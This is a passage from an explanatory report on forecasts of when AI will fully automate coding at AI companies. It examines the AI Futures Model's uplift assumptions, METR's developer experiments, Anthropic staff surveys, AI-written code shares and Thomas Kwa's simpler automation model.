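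In its reply to titotal, AI Futures Project estimated that fixing this bug alone would have moved the old model's median by nine months. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. These figures come from many simulations with varying inputs, so they cannot be added to the delays in the table.

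### Simplifications in the formulas

The model divides a company's computing power among training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions. Kwa asked why it didn't use the best division instead. Halstead replied that the forecasters had expected this to matter less than other things, and that "best" was hard to define. For example, a company that wanted the most capable AI by the end of the year would spend all its computing power on experiments until some date and then all of it on training, but setting such deadlines seemed artificial to him. He suggested testing whether moving one chip from AI coders to experiments would change the speed of research. It wouldn't if the division were the best one for research, but he bet that it would.

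A company can always keep its current division, so being free to change it can only speed up research. The fixed proportions are therefore more likely to make the model's speedups too small than too large. The effect could be substantial, since in the worked example, doubling the computing power for experiments today would raise throughput by a third, about as much as raising coding uplift from 1.8 to 9.

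The experiment formula is also least certain in the cases that matter most to the forecast. Kwa pointed out that its estimates come from asking what human researchers would do with ten times the computing power or with unlimited labor. Very capable AIs might design experiments that need less computing power, which would raise the limit on what coding labor can achieve.

The formulas also simplify how people work with AI coders. A task is either automated or not, and once AI can do it, people spend no time on it. In practice, engineers describe the task, wait, read the result and often send it back. Suppose that checking AI's work on a task takes a fifth as long as doing the task by hand, and that tasks cannot substitute for each other. The uplift is then 1.7 instead of 2 at a share of 50%, and 3.6 instead of 10 at 90%. Even at 100%, checking would limit the uplift to 5, so an AC has to be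 good enough that nobody needs to check its work.

Halstead acknowledged this weakness soon after the launch. He wrote that economists commonly model automation by combining tasks this way, but that this doesn't necessarily make it a good method. He thought a more detailed account of how people delegate work to AI and review it would be more accurate, but the forecasters had not worked one out in time.

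## Checking the projection against measurements and a simpler model

Nobody can directly count the coding tasks that AIs can do at an AI company, so any check on the automation share has to infer it from other evidence. Researchers have timed developers with and without AI, asked staff how much more they get done with AI, and counted the work that AI produces. Thomas Kwa of METR has also built a much smaller model of the same process, which shows how much the forecast depends on the details of the AI Futures Model.

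### Timing developers with and without AI

The low estimate of 1.04 to 1.2 comes from an experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025. Fifty-seven experienced open-source developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Ten of the developers had taken part in an earlier METR experiment, in which AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the new experiment, AI cut their time per task by 18%, a speedup of about 1.2. For the 47 new recruits, it cut the time by 4%, a speedup of 1.04. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

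METR thinks the true speedup is probably higher. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long each task took.

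The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* gives a rough idea of how much speedup this selection could hide. It used values deliberately chosen to favor high speedups and found a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% for METR's results overall. Selection could therefore explain a good part of the gap between METR's recruits and its returning developers, but probably not the gap between METR's results and Anthropic's surveys.

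### Asking Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a document on the abilities and risks of a model released in September 2025, describes a survey of seven researchers. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. Six estimated how much it raised their productivity: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%, or 1.25 times their productivity without the model. According to AI Futures Project, the participants came from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

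Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that staff estimates of their productivity, relative to using no AI, varied widely and had a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes what appears to be the same survey. In March, 130 people from its research teams estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview on projects they would have worked on anyway, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Earlier, 16 staff had rated Claude Opus 4.6, with estimated boosts from 30% to 700%.

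In another survey about Mythos Preview, only one of 18 people thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. They said its weaknesses included managing ambiguous week-long tasks and checking its own work. People can therefore report a large uplift from an AI that is still far from replacing them, and the Automated Coder (AC) milestone requires replacement.

### Faster workers or more workers

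The AI Futures Model starts from parallel uplift, the number of engineers that AI is equivalent to. METR timed individuals on single tasks, and Anthropic asked individuals about their own productivity, so both results are closer to serial uplift.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt criticized Anthropic for not explaining which kind of uplift it meant. He described a third kind besides serial and parallel uplift, which is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This can be much larger than the other two if people choose work that AI makes easy. His rough guess for serial uplift was 1.55 across all research labor and 1.75 for engineering alone. The August version of the AI Futures Model also drew on his private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research labor. The forecasters assumed the figure for coding alone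 would be higher, but did not specify whether 1.7 was serial or parallel uplift.

Because serial uplift in the model is roughly the square root of parallel uplift, squaring each figure shows what it would mean if it were serial:

| Source | Figure | Parallel uplift if the figure is serial |
|---|---|---|
| METR, late 2025 | 1.04 to 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 4 | 16 |
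| Greenblatt, published | 1.55 | 2.4 |
| Greenblatt, private | 1.7 | 2.9 |

A parallel uplift of 16 in April 2026 would have been close to Kokotajlo's value of 20 for AC, and with a doubling time of five months, AC would have been less than two months away. Greenblatt thought a serial uplift of 4 very unlikely, and said that believing it would cut his median time to AC from four years to about 1.3. The forecasters entered the 4 as parallel uplift, the more cautious reading. That reading may be wrong for Greenblatt's 1.7. If he meant serial uplift, as in his published estimates, the 1.7 equals a parallel uplift of 2.9, well above Kokotajlo's median of 2.

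The same ambiguity may explain a disagreement about research speed. Anthropic estimated that an uplift of 4 made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Greenblatt found this far too high. He assumed that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, so that with serial uplift $s$,

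$$\text{speed of progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,s^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

This gives about 1.75 for a serial uplift of 4 and reaches 2 at 5.3. But if Anthropic's figures are parallel uplifts, 40 corresponds to a serial uplift of 6.3, and the two estimates nearly agree. The March survey asked people about their own output, which counts against this explanation.

### How fast uplift is growing

AI Futures Project also used the Anthropic surveys to estimate a trend. Over seven months, reported uplift went from 1.25 to 4, so uplift minus 1 went from 0.25 to 3. The doubling time is

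$$\frac{7}{\log_2(3/0.25)} \approx 2 \text{ months}$$

The forecasters thought this doubling time was too short because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend. They replaced its release date with the date when a model that capable would have appeared if Anthropic had stayed on trend, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months.

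Anthropic's staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but the forecasters argue that this matters less for the trend, as long as the exaggeration isn't growing. If people always report three times their real gain, the real gain rose from 0.08 to 1. That is still a twelvefold rise with the same doubling time, although the final uplift is 2, not 4. The doubling time stays the same only if people exaggerate in proportion to the gain. If they always add 0.2 to the true uplift, the real gain rose from 0.05 to 2.8, and the doubling time falls to 1.2 months.

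The two figures are also hard to compare directly, because the first is a median of six answers from heavy users and the second is a geometric mean from a much larger group. The first group's geometric mean is 1.35, which gives a doubling time of 2.3 months before the correction for Mythos Preview. Heavy users probably gained more than their colleagues, in which case typical uplift started lower and grew faster.

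In a podcast interview in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave much lower estimates that imply a similar trend. He put the total speedup from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before, which amounts to doubling every three to four months. These figures are also guesses, and they cover a broader quantity than coding uplift, but they make it seem less likely that the growth rate merely reflects enthusiastic answers to one survey.

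Research speed provides another check on the forecast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The research speedup of 1.7 that the forecasters derived from METR's later estimate is hard to explain by coding alone. Under the model's formulas, if unlimited coding labor would make research 20 times as fast, a speedup of 1.7 requires a parallel uplift of about 22, which is already in the range expected at AC. Either coding uplift was much higher than the forecasters thought, or AI was helping with more than coding, or computing power limits research less than the model assumes.

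### AI-written code and AI-led research

Anthropic publishes figures that look more like an automation share. Before Claude Code's release in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. In September 2026 it wrote over 90% of code contributions, according to the company's IPO filing, as reported in the Chinese news item *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026).

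The 90% figure counts code regardless of its difficulty or the human time spent specifying and reviewing it. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. If 90% were the automation share, the AI Futures Model's short formula for uplift would give about 32, the value the full model projects at AC.

The volume of code is growing much faster than any estimate of uplift. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. One quarter later, daily contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing.

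Greenblatt finds it hard to convert the share of lines that AI writes into uplift, partly because it is unclear how to count the time people spend learning enough about a task to tell an AI what to do. He also thinks uplift estimates need to allow for low-value tasks that people do only because they have AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for four years, so it did not gain four years of labor.

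Epoch AI found the same problem when it studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors made changes estimated to total more than 24 hours of work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

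The figure for research is far lower. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic dated this figure to August, based it on ratings by its own models, and put the February share at under 1%.

This figure also differs from the automation share because it covers research as well as coding, and the AI Futures Model handles much of research separately, as research taste. It also counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, whereas the automation share counts tasks that AI can do, whoever directs the project. An AI could do every coding task in a project that a person leads. Under the model's short formula, a share of 26% would give an uplift of about 1.6, compared with 32 for a share of 90%, so 26% and 90% cannot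 both be the model's share.

### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa published his model in February 2026, after about 15 hours of work. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. It consists of two equations:

$$\dot S = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,[\ln(CS) - \ln E_{50}]\big)$$

The first equation gives the growth of software efficiency $S$. Human labor $L$ is divided by $1-f$ because all of it goes into the tasks AI can't do. $C$ is computing power, $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ determine how much labor and computing power contribute, and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

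The second equation gives the automated share $f$. $CS$ is effective compute, $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $\sigma$ is a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1. The steepness $v$ determines how much more capability each further step in automation takes. $f$ covers all AI research and development, because the model doesn't separate coding from research taste.

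Kwa drew most of the inputs from ranges, which he called educated guesses:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Automated share in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| $1/v$ | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| $\beta$ | 0.3 to 1 |
| $\alpha+\zeta$ | 0.8 to 1 |
| $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labor | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
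| Computing power | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The range for $1/v$ means that effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%.

The median date for 99% automation is 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. The automation date depends most on $v$ and $\beta$, and it falls after 2036 only if both are unfavorable. Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own views were more uncertain than its output.

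Three of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative: capability does not grow superexponentially, the automated share approaches 100% without reaching it, and plentiful work on automated tasks does nothing to make up for scarce work on the others.

Kwa identified one difference from the AI Futures Model that makes progress faster in his own model. He combined labor and computing power with a Cobb-Douglas function, so neither puts an absolute limit on research. Lifland considered this reasonable in Kwa's model but not in the AI Futures Model, where full automation of coding makes labor far more plentiful relative to computing power. Kwa's model also seems to allow faster progress because it assumes that AI is never the bottleneck on tasks it can do, while the AI Futures Model gives AI coders limited computing power.

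The two models are closer than their headline dates suggest. Kwa equated 95% automation of AI research and development with roughly 100% of coding, so his 99% is a later milestone than AC. The second equation gives 95% around the end of 2029 and 99% in 2031 if the initial share is 37.5%, $v$ is mid-range and effective compute grows thirteenfold every year. The full simulations differ because growth in the inputs slows after 2029, improvements get harder to find, and AI speeds up research.

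### Kwa's backtest and Lifland's replies

Kwa thought he couldn't test his model on years before 2025, because AI had automated so little by then. But he used 2025 to argue against the latest dates the AI Futures Model can produce, which come from assuming that time horizons grow only exponentially.

His argument uses the log odds of the automated share, $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$, which rise in a straight line when the share follows a logistic curve. He took the share to be at most 20% at the start of 2025, which is −1.39 in log odds. A year later it was 37.5%, or −0.51, so the log odds had risen by 0.88 while time horizons grew about eightfold. Reaching a share of 95%, or 2.94, would take 3.95 more rises of that size. Growing eightfold 3.95 times multiplies the time horizon by about 3,700, from just under eight hours to about 14 working years. AC would then require that time horizon, which is far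 below Lifland's 125 years. If the share at the start of 2025 was less than 20%, the curve is steeper and the required time horizon is even shorter.

Lifland thought there was too little evidence for such a calculation, including on whether automation follows a logistic curve. He also pointed out that the AI Futures Model at the time did not use the curve to set the capability level of AC.

Lifland also corrected the uplift of 1.6 from which Kwa had obtained 37.5%. Kwa took it from the model's website, which was out of date, and the forecasters' median was 1.8. With 1.8, the share at the start of 2026 becomes 44%, and the same calculation puts 95% at a time horizon of about 1.1 years instead of 14. This strengthens Kwa's case against 125 years, and the new figure happens to be close to Kokotajlo's requirement of one year. It also supports Lifland's point about thin evidence, since a difference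 of 0.2 in a guess about uplift changed the answer thirteenfold.

In August, the forecasters moved toward Kwa's approach, and when the model dates AC from uplift, the curve does help set the capability level. The simple version of the new method is in fact very close to Kwa's. In his formula uplift is $1/(1-f)$, so

$$\text{uplift} - 1 = \frac{f}{1-f}$$

If uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, as the simple method assumes, the share follows a logistic curve. Kwa's 95% corresponds to an uplift of 20, the same value Kokotajlo chose for AC. They differ mainly on how fast uplift grows. Kwa's original figures for 2025 imply that uplift minus 1 doubled in about nine and a half months, while Kokotajlo's August estimate was five months.
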